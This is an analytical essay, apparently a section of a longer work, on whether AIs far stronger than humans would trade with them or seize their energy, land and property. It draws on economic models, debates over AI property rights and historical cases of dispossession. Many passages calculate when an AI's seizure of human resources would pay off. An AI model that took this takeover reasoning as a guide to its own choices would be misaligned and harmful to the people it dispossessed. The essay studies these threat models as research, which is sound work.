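The theorem shows that two parties who can each walk away will do at least as well by trading as by not trading, but it doesn't account for what one could gain by robbing the other. In the hamburger example, an AI that gives two hamburgers for each video saves 10 joules each time, or 10,000 joules a day if the human makes 1,000 videos. Taking the human's energy would bring it 10 million joules a day. If the AI would lose only the trade when an attempt failed, it would do better to try whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests that a chance of 1 in 50,000 would be enough, but that figure leaves out the lost trade.

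The essay argues that the peaceful trade common between countries and their much weaker neighbours is poor evidence about how AIs would treat humans. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Much of a conquered country's value lies in its people and infrastructure. War damages both, and an occupier then has to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Leaders also need the support of their own elites and public. An AI that could replace the people and infrastructure more cheaply than it could maintain them would have fewer of these reasons to avoid conquest.

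In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against the idea that AIs far more capable than humans would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If such an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

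Humanity could not count on buying the sunlight either. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit and still refuse to pay $77 for it if he could buy one elsewhere for less. Humans could buy the sunlight only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd, and the hamburger example suggests he is right.

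This argument is a good reply to anyone who relies on abundance alone. However, it assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight and could take it with almost no loss to itself. Yudkowsky defends the first assumption by arguing that companies profit from AIs that pursue goals tenaciously and will keep building them. The second holds only for an AI that humans can no longer resist. An AI in the middle range of power that Salib and Goldstein have in mind would risk a war by seizing humanity's energy.

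Yudkowsky also points out that the theorem assumes workers go on existing whatever they earn. Horses are the usual counterexample. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save most of them once motor vehicles arrived. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959. Smith accepts the comparison and attributes the decline to the resources horses needed. Their feed became cheaper, but they also needed urban land for stables and people to care for them, and both had more profitable uses by then.

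What happened to horses shows that a comparative advantage does not guarantee an income that covers one's upkeep. It is a weaker guide to what would happen to humans, who can learn new trades, refuse bad offers and vote for governments that protect them. The most important difference is that humans own land and machines. But ownership protects people only if others respect it. Europeans traded with Native Americans for centuries and still took most of their land. As Yudkowsky says, the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the work of the people living on it.

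### What economic models predict for wages

Economists who model full automation mostly leave out robbery and ask what humans would earn in a competitive market once machines could do all their work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and that everyone earns what their work adds to output. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which need not. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though humans may still do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

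If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the computing power of all machines, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output of one unit of computing power. A worker's wage is *A* times the computing power needed to replicate that worker. Suppose *A* is 1 and *H* is 100. When machines also supply 100 units, output is 200 and workers get half of it. When machines supply 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and workers get 1 per cent. Their pay is 100 in both cases. Those who keep supplementary work to themselves earn even less than the cost of replicating them, because otherwise machines would take over.

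This seems to contradict the idea that each side specialises in its comparative advantage. Restrepo explains that if only humans did some bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew. The economy would soon gain by putting machines on that task too, and the cost of the machines would then set the price of the work. Restrepo's basic model also limits Smith's claim that the value of AI's alternative uses grows without end, because the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, and so do wages. In a version where AI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising *A*, so wages would rise too, though always more slowly than output.

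Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Any representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also depends on land or other scarce resources, because workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already use machines that raise their pay. In the past, wages have fallen when automation took over the tasks that required most of a worker's expertise.

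Land is central to the more pessimistic forecast that Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published through Epoch AI. He counts AIs as additional workers who can do any job, and writes output as

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds, *a* *A* *L*<sup>*a*−1</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>, which falls as the number of workers rises unless something else makes up for it. The table uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

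| What grows while land stays fixed | Change in wages | Improvement in technology needed to keep wages level |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 100-fold, capital unchanged | −84% | 6.3-fold |
| Labour and capital 100-fold | −37% | 1.6-fold |
| Labour and capital 1,000,000-fold | −75% | 4-fold |

The table suggests that wages would hold up fairly well if capital kept pace with AI, since better technology could make up for the shortage of land for a long time. Wages would fall steeply if AIs multiplied faster than the factories and railways they worked with. Barnett thinks this second case is plausible, because the supply of computing power has been doubling every few years and a country can't double its railways nearly so fast. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own judgements, because the model has no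 dates.

Barnett argues that invention must slow down eventually. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That makes a limit very likely, but it is little evidence about whether invention will slow this century. Barnett also explains why wages might not stop falling at subsistence. Before the Industrial Revolution they usually did, because people died when wages fell too low, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AIs that could run on less energy than humans need would prevent that shortage.

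High wages before full automation would not show that human work was safe. In *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to rise with automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Restrepo's model has a similar effect when the pace of automation depends on inventions. The only workers who can do a bottleneck task can earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as a machine can do the task. When the pace depends on computing power, wages change more gradually.

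The newest of these models, from Edhan and Hellman (2026), treats AI as something that does the work of labour but that investors can accumulate like capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* finds that more AI lowers total income from human work if AI can easily replace humans, and raises it if the two are poor substitutes. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs are left for humans, even as average pay in those jobs rises. If employment fell from 100 million people earning $50,000 each to 10 million earning $60,000, average pay would rise by 20 per cent and total pay would fall by 88 per cent. Average wages would be a misleading measure of how people were doing overall because they would exclude the 90 million no longer employed.

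### Living on property instead of wages

People whose wages fall below subsistence can still survive if they have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, partly through their investments. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and has an interest in this being true. Suppose two neighbours each earn $40,000 from work, and one also gets $5,000 from shares. If automation cuts their wages to $2,000 and raises the income from shares tenfold, the shareholder will have $52,000 and the other will have $2,000.

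Restrepo similarly argues that even if land and other resources are scarce, the combined income from everything except computing power would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but many people own little besides their ability to work. He suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

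Cheap goods may not help people who rent their homes. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods cheap while land and energy connections stay scarce. If people then spend less in total on the automated goods, they have more money to bid for land, and rents rise. Suppose a household spends 50 of its income of 100 on such goods, and their price halves. If it buys one and a half times as much as before, it spends 37.5 and has 62.5 left for everything else, so rents rise and the landlord gains much of what the tenant saves. If it buys three times as much, it spends 75 and has only 25 left, so rents fall.

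The optimists also disagree about who would own the AIs. Smith assumes that humans own them and receive the profits, and he worries that AIs will successfully demand ownership for themselves. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AIs would keep what they earn, so humans could not count on AI profits and would have to live on what they already owned and what they sold to AIs or one another.

Humans can also sell the use of their savings. Edhan and Hellman note that part of the money for automation may have to come from workers, whose incomes automation may reduce. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings out of income from capital and AI can pay for further automation without workers' help. Suppose automation requires investment of 100 a year, and the owners of capital and AI save a fifth of their income. When that income is 400, they save 80 and need 20 from workers. When it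 reaches 500, they save 100 and need nothing from workers, who can no longer slow automation by withholding their savings. Investors who expect this may start to rely less on workers' savings even while the money is still useful.

Income from property depends much more on other people's restraint than income from work does. An underpaid worker can stop working, and anyone who drives out a skilled worker loses the skill, but a stolen power station or field of solar panels goes on producing electricity. An actor that needs human work has a reason to keep humans alive and cooperative, whereas one that only wants their land may do better without them. Thompson and colleagues warn that owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive even the market value of their work. The economic models assume that every owner gets paid, so they cannot show why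 powerful actors would go on respecting the property of people whose work they no longer need.

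## Property rules as a convention that AIs might want to keep

One reason to respect the property of people who produce nothing is that robbing them could make everyone else's property less safe. If so, AIs might leave humans' land and shares alone to protect their own property, even if they didn't like humans or want to buy anything from them.

Robin Hanson sketched the idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post from 2009. He compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares much more about low prices, familiar people and little crime than about the locals' values. Humans will be in the same position once robots are far more capable than humans. Hanson thinks humans could still live comfortably if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*,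 a later response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he adds contracts in which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to stay loyal. Their descendants might honour such contracts for fear that breaking them would lead to "further unraveling of contract practice".

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much stronger than humans, but she explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* why she partly changed her mind. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group attacks. People who want to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, and anyone they approach may report them. If they succeed, they show that a majority can rob a minority, so each of them has to worry about being in the next minority. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, but both disappear if one actor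 is stronger than all the others combined.

Matthew Barnett, who thinks wages may fall below subsistence, has applied the same reasoning to people who live on investments and pensions. He points out that societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they might be next. AIs may similarly become obsolete as newer models replace them, and they would then want a rule that protects owners who no longer work.

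Guive Assadi builds on this idea in *The case for AI property rights*, where he proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. He works for Mechanize, which published *Life after work*, so his employer has an interest in his conclusion. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights, but their argument relies on AIs wanting to trade with humans. Assadi expects his to hold even if human work is worthless and people live entirely on rents and dividends.

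Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could easily win a war against Alaska or amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights. Assadi thinks other Americans refrain from seizing this wealth partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners in other states would fear for their possessions and stop investing. His ranking of these two motives is hard to test, because Americans have never faced the choice without caring about Alaskans.

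Assadi's evidence that a loss of trust would be damaging comes from Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under the policy of War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The world war and the civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks were also robbing peasants and factory owners whose work and investment they needed, whereas AIs would not need the work of humans who lived on rents. The Russian case is good evidence that AIs would lose a lot if theft spread to working AIs, but weak evidence that robbing idle humans would make it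 spread.

Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi wants AIs to have something to lose. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, and it would have to weigh that income against the risks of a revolution. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, adds that regulators can fine an AI that has assets.

### When the fear of being next is strong enough

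A simple calculation shows how strong the fear has to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all assets, AIs own the rest, and the AIs could seize everything humans own at no cost. They would gain *h*/(1 − *h*) of what they already hold. Let *p* be the chance that theft then spreads among the AIs, and *L* the fraction of their holdings that they would lose if it did, including lost trade and investment. Restraint pays only if

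*p* × *L* > *h*/(1 − *h*).

If humans own 5 per cent of everything, the AIs would increase their holdings by about 5.3 per cent by seizing it. If they would lose half of their original holdings should theft spread, they do better by leaving human property alone when the chance of its spreading is above about 10.5 per cent. If humans own 90 per cent, a seizure would multiply the AIs' holdings by ten, which would outweigh any risk to the tenth they started with.

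This condition may be a little too strict, because the AIs could also lose part of what they had stolen if theft spread. In that case, restraint leaves them better off when *p* × *L* is greater than *h*. The table shows both versions for a loss of one half.

| Human share of all assets | AIs' gain from seizing it | Chance of spreading needed if only the AIs' original holdings are at risk | Chance needed if the stolen assets are at risk too |
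|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 67% | no chance is high enough | 80% |
| 90% | 900% | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |

Alaska holds less than 1 per cent of American wealth, so by this standard even a 2 per cent chance that theft would spread would be enough to deter the other states from seizing it. Humans would hold such a small share only after AIs owned nearly everything.

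Humans currently own everything and AIs own nothing, so an AI has no reason to hold back from seizing human property for fear that its own will be seized next. Human property is safe from AIs for now because they can't take and keep it. The danger would be greatest if AIs became able to take it while they still owned little. Suppose AIs hold 10 per cent of all assets and would lose all of it if they tried to seize the rest and failed. Suppose they also see an even chance that a successful seizure would lead to others in which they lost half of their original holdings. They would do better to try if their chance of success was above about 10 per cent. If they held 95 per cent and everything else was the same, they would do better not to try even if they were sure to succeed.

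How long this period would last depends on how fast AIs accumulate wealth. Under the stricter condition, the threat of losing half their holdings could begin to deter AIs only once the human share of wealth fell below a third. If AIs started with 1 per cent of all assets, and their wealth grew by 30 per cent a year while human wealth grew by 3 per cent, that would take about 23 years. If AI wealth grew by only 15 per cent a year, it would take about 48 years.

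Assadi's other argument for property rights would make this period longer. He expects the rights to encourage companies to build AIs that share human goals, because a company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages. But an AI that gives most of its wages to its maker saves little, so it has little to lose. Filan objects in the interview that if a company can train an AI to give away its income, it can probably train it to do whatever else humans want, and the property rights add little. Assadi replies that later AIs may drift away from the goals of the first ones, and that humans will need the protection then. He also suggests a compromise in which the company keeps a stake of less than 100 per cent in its AI's earnings.

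The calculation treats all AIs as one owner, which leaves out the difference between one AI stealing alone and all of them stealing together. An AI that held 1 per cent of all assets and took the humans' 5 per cent would be six times as rich, and even losing its original 1 per cent would leave it much richer than before. The other AIs would gain nothing from the theft and would share the risk of further thefts, so they would have good reason to stop the thief. Human property would then depend on whether they could. If all the AIs took part, each would gain much less, but nobody would be left to stop them.

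Theft could also start by mistake. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to rob humans even though this would leave it worse off. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39 per cent with 100 AIs and above 99 per cent with 1,000. One successful theft would make the next more attractive, because the thief would have less trust left to destroy. Assadi calls this "somewhat concerning" and hopes that AIs would police one another.

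### Who would expect to be next

The fear deters theft only if AIs see a theft from humans as evidence that they might be robbed too. Filan doubts that they would. He thinks AIs could easily distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who do none and rob only the second group, so any AI that still worked would be safe.

Assadi answers by supposing three kinds of AI, of low, medium and high ability. The weakest kind may be useful today, but it will one day be as obsolete as humans and still have savings, so it would be foolish to help establish a rule that the useless lose their property. This answer works only if AI progress continues long after humans have stopped working, and if old AIs survive as owners instead of being upgraded into new ones. Assadi asks why humans couldn't also keep upgrading themselves if AIs can. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can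 design them for it. That seems right, but Assadi needs only that humans could be upgraded at a bearable cost.

Filan imagines a world in which AIs that are sure they will never become obsolete do 60 per cent of all work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi thinks the strongest AIs might still leave human property alone, because weaker AIs that feared for their own savings could strike or demand more pay. If the weaker AIs earned 40 of every 100 units of yearly income and demanded a tenth more after a theft from humans, the strongest AIs would lose 4 units a year. The theft would then pay only if the human property brought in more than that each year.

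Filan points out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option no human conqueror had. Americans who conquered Alaska, for example, could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replies that computers are easier to break than land, so the threatened AIs could wreck their own data centres and leave nothing to steal. He adds that small, cheap models will probably always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they had destroyed. Neither claims to know how well owners could protect valuable computers from sabotage.

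### Rules that leave humans out

AIs could want secure property among themselves without wanting a rule that covers humans. Assadi describes the security of property as a focal point, a solution that each party chooses because it expects the others to choose it. Existing law has an advantage because everyone already knows it. But he accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule, and he considers three rules that they might prefer.

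In one scenario, a single dominant AI owns everything. It would have no equals to alarm by stealing. Assadi concedes that property rights would offer little protection against such an AI, but he gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance to the rapid self-improvement that he thinks would produce it.

Another possible rule would recognise property rights only for those who are extremely good at making and keeping agreements. AIs that could verify each other's intentions, for instance, might not need a general rule that also covered less capable parties. Assadi doubts that such a gap in ability would be enough to make them adopt the narrower rule. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with software and contracts that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi thinks parties can keep trading at whatever level they both understand,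 provided they started out under the same law.

However, the ice cream seller also has the protection of courts and police, which are stronger than Amazon and would punish it for robbing him. Once AIs ran most of the economy, and perhaps most of the courts and police too, there might be no stronger party to enforce the law against them. The example would be more convincing if large companies had refrained from robbing small traders in a place where the companies were the government.

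The remaining rule would give property to AIs and not to humans. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite along this line, since most ways of dividing the world never lead to war. He expects AIs to differ widely in their skills and to work beside humans in mixed organisations, so rival groups would contain both. He thinks the line between AIs and humans would become obvious if humans denied AIs any rights, and he cites slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804.

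Haiti supports his point about rebellion, but it also shows that people can settle on a rule that leaves others out. Its 1805 constitution declared property sacred, yet it confiscated what had belonged to white French owners and, with a few exceptions, barred white people from owning land. The rule protected citizens' property from one another because everyone could tell who was covered.

Grace anticipated this difficulty. A theft from a clearly separate group may look like a special case, so a second theft is less likely and the thieves have less to fear. She therefore thinks humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with no obvious place to draw the line. She also warns against giving humans and robots different laws from the start. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's version of AI rights, because its special limits and duties for AIs would write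 the line between AIs and humans into law, though they may be sensible for other reasons.

### Hens, mice and pigs

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think AIs would find it easy to respect each other's property and ignore ours. They set out their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours. Likewise, they argue, an AI that saw another take a human's land would learn nothing about whether its own land was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that there will be several comparable AIs, and they expect that any AIs that did coexist could inspect one another's minds instead of judging by behaviour.

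They then imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. The mice choose by running over a board marked with options, and the humans are supposed to obey. It is safe to predict that the humans would soon hold the real power and that the laws would change to match, even though nobody could say when or how this would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world of powerful AIs in which humans owned nearly everything would be just as unstable. The simple condition above leads to the same conclusion, since the fear of spreading theft does not protect humans while they own nearly everything.

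The comparison with hens is less convincing. Hens have no part in human property law, whereas AIs would be using law that humans wrote, and might own land they had bought from humans. If AIs declared that humans could not own things, they would have to explain why those purchases were still valid. They could avoid this by confirming every title that an AI held on a certain date, but they would all have to agree on the date, and some AIs would lose from the choice.

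In the interview with Filan, Assadi argues that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows Grace's example of ants, which could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and pay them. Filan replies that AIs may organise themselves in ways that humans can't grasp either. He also observes that people kill pigs without worrying about the example they are setting for AIs. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect anyone else's life, so there is no shared rule to break. He adds that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about how AIs might treat them, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat.

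*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the same side as Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that AIs might recognise each other's property as countries recognise each other's borders, but that humans wouldn't be parties to the agreement. Even an AI that respected human contracts, it adds, could probably persuade people to sign away what they owned. One commenter argues that human wealth will survive because the rich and powerful will want to keep it and nobody will have time to replace the system during a rapid transition. This assumes that AIs follow their makers' instructions. If AIs are misaligned, the commenter writes, "obviously nobody gets anything", so the argument doesn't rely on AIs respecting human property for fear that their own will be taken next.

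AIs could also take human property without breaking any rule that they wanted to keep. Suppose AIs had most of the votes in a government that taxed all land at 5 per cent of its value a year. AIs that earned 20 per cent from their land could pay easily. Humans who earned 2 per cent and had no wages would have to sell 3 per cent of their land each year to pay the rest, and after 23 years they would have about half of it left. The tax would treat every owner alike, so it would give no AI reason to fear that its own property would be singled out. Hanson noted a version of this problem in 2009, that newcomers with votes might overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

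### What strong societies did to weaker ones

Yudkowsky and Soares say that until fairly recently people didn't respect the property of other cultures. Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that some of those who did acted against their own interests. If he is also right that robbing outsiders makes property less secure among the robbers, the societies that did the robbing should show signs of it.

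The best-known economic model of such a case is Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994). Truth on the Market's summary of the article, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, explains that European settlers arrived in North America with royal charters to land that Native American tribes already held. Each side then had to press its claim or give it up. According to *Raiding and Trading in the American West* in The American Conservative, the choice between fighting and negotiating depended on how much the sides would lose by each. Better weapons on one side meant that it would lose less by fighting, which made violence more likely.

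An example shows what this kind of bargaining gives the weaker side. Suppose some land is worth 100 to both the settlers and the tribe, the settlers have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and a war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 70 to the settlers and 10 to the tribe, so both prefer a sale at any price between 10 and 30. The tribe avoids a war but gets less than a third of what the land is worth. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, the price falls to between zero and 20. If taxpayers elsewhere then pay for the settlers' army, the settlers will offer no more than 10, and even a modest cost of negotiating could make them prefer to fight.

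The historical record fits this quite well. An article from the Independent Institute, which draws on Anderson and McChesney, reports that trade and cooperation between settlers and Native Americans were much more common than violence in the first half of the nineteenth century. By the twentieth century, payments for Native American land had reached about $800 million. *The elasticity of force* (Scott Wood, 1992) studied the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. Wars became more frequent after the Civil War. According to a book review from the Independent Institute, Anderson attributes this to a standing army that needed someone to fight. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion, and Activism* (2020) objects to treating the absence of war as consent, because coercion is itself a form of violence.

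This is evidence for a different kind of restraint from the one Assadi relies on. The settlers in these accounts negotiated when war was a heavy burden and fought once it became a light one. They did not hold back out of fear that taking a tribe's land would put their own farms at risk.

Assadi's fullest example is the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees took up modern farming and formed a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration sided with the settlers and forced the Cherokees to move west. Assadi considers this not only unjust but also irrational, because other tribes learned they could not trust American treaties, which made later wars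 more costly.

That cost was real, but it came from other outsiders who had reason to expect the same treatment. White Georgians showed little sign of feeling less secure. In 1832 the state gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, and the winners could hold, sell and bequeath it like any other land. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) points out that standard histories credit American growth partly to secure private property but say little about the dispossession of Indigenous nations. The government protected citizens' property in the same decades that it took property from Indigenous nations.

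The Cherokee case also weakens Assadi's claim that sharing a legal system protects the weaker party. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. They were still removed, under the Treaty of New Echota of 1835, in which a small group that did not represent the Cherokee government gave up the land for $5 million. A historian who counted treaties and payments would record this as a trade.

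In British India the conquerors left much more in local hands. Some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, to independent India. Assadi mentions similar cases elsewhere. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Mongols, is said to have persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. These conquerors spared people who could govern, farm and pay taxes. Humans who did no work useful to AIs could not count on being spared for that reason. Taking wealth from India also did not make property less secure in Britain, where London remained a centre of world finance.

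Tasmania is the closest example Assadi finds of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before the British arrived around 1800, and its people had far simpler technology than the British. They also had no central authority that the British could have made a treaty with. Colonists killed many of them, and the government moved most of the survivors to a settlement offshore, where nearly all of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today include descendants of women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. The colonists continued to respect each other's titles to the land they had taken.

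Persecution has sometimes spread further than its supporters expected. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Yet most Germans outside the persecuted groups kept their homes and businesses, and many bought Jewish property cheaply. The Portuguese Inquisition, by contrast, frightened merchants who were not its targets, because its prisoners owed them money.

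The Portuguese case suggests that humans' property would be safer if AIs had a stake in it. An AI that had lent money to a human, or owned shares in the same company, would lose directly if another AI seized the human's assets. A field that a human owned outright and no AI rented would have much less protection. The conquerors in the American, Indian and Tasmanian cases had few such ties to the property they took, and could easily tell whose property was at risk.

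Assadi draws a different lesson from the same history. He thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, as in Tasmania. If AIs joined the human economy gradually, he thinks their relationship with humans would be more like Amazon's with the ice cream seller. He told Filan that the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These estimates are guesses, and they exclude other losses that people would care about. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property in any case, and some people to keep losing theirs in wars and revolutions.

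## When a much stronger party gains by taking less

Yelü Chucai advised the Mongols to tax the Chinese because living farmers would bring in more than empty pasture. The Mongols could accept this argument without respecting anyone's property. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that is far stronger than humans and gives their welfare no weight.

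Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and therefore needs zinc, which humans own. He then weakens the humans step by step. At first they can punish theft. Later they can only flee to a rival AI, and then they cannot flee either. In the final case, the AI has a single chance to rob them. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares little about the future.

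### Punishment and flight

Suppose the AI gains 20 by buying zinc and 100 by stealing it, but loses 50 if humans take the zinc back and cut its power supply. The threat deters the AI only if it expects humans to carry it out. If humans lose 30 by tolerating a theft and 10 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they lose 40 by punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. His game has only one round, though, and humans who expected many thefts might accept the loss of 40 once to discourage the rest.

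Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each in control of its own region. If the AI takes everything, humans move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything now, *s* what it gains in each later year after such a seizure, and *T* what it gains each year if it only ever takes part. With a discount factor of *d*, taking part every year is worth *T*/(1 − *d*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

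*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 70/90, or about 0.78, for restraint to be worth as much as seizure. At 0.9, restraint is worth 300 and seizure 190. At 0.7, restraint is worth 100 and seizure 123. If robbing humans did less damage to their later output, so that *s* was 25, the minimum discount factor would rise to about 0.93.

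Even a patient AI never pays for its zinc here, because Thompson assumes that it could still steal more after people had fled than it would earn by trading. Competition lets humans move to an AI that steals less, in what he calls a "market for theft". This works only if some rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder, and if people can take production with them, which they can't do with a zinc deposit. The AI might also prevent it by closing its borders, much as feudal lords tied serfs to the land, or by agreeing with its rivals not to compete for humans.

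Insecurity lowers an AI's discount factor here, as it does in trade, and can push it below even the modest 0.78 required. An AI that would otherwise value next year at 95 per cent of this year will take everything if it sees more than an 18 per cent yearly chance of losing its humans to a rival. Thompson rules this out by assuming that no AI can rob humans in another's region. Without that assumption, having several AIs would give humans somewhere to escape to, but it would also give each AI less reason to look after the humans it had.

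### A ruler with no rivals

In Thompson's model, humans have no moves left if one AI rules alone. Whether the AI takes everything still depends on the same condition, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce much the following year. The AI therefore has what economists call an encompassing interest, meaning that it receives so large a share of its subjects' output that it loses when they become poorer.

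The idea comes from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares roving bandits with stationary ones. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A stationary bandit stays, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as a tax. Olson's example is the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. Olson likens such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A ruler who collects a third of all income will spend money on public order as long as each extra dollar spent raises the country's income by at least three dollars.

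The same ruler will also tax as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A rate of 50 per cent brings in the most revenue. People produce 50, the ruler takes 25 and they keep 25. He leaves them that much only because they would work less if he took more. An AI that could measure how much each person could produce might demand a fixed amount instead, and leave people little more than they need to live on.

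Olson is less confident about autocrats than Thompson's use of his work might suggest. He thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all the revenue they could. If a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains more by confiscating it. He may promise not to, but no judge can hold him to it. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. His theory explains why people may prefer a dictator to anarchy, but it doesn't imply that their property is secure under one.

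Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether real dictators, such as Stalin and Mao, behaved like the profit-maximising owners in Olson's theory. A paperclip maximiser might fit the theory better than they did, but an AI that cared how humans lived or what they believed might not, since it could be willing to give up output to change either.

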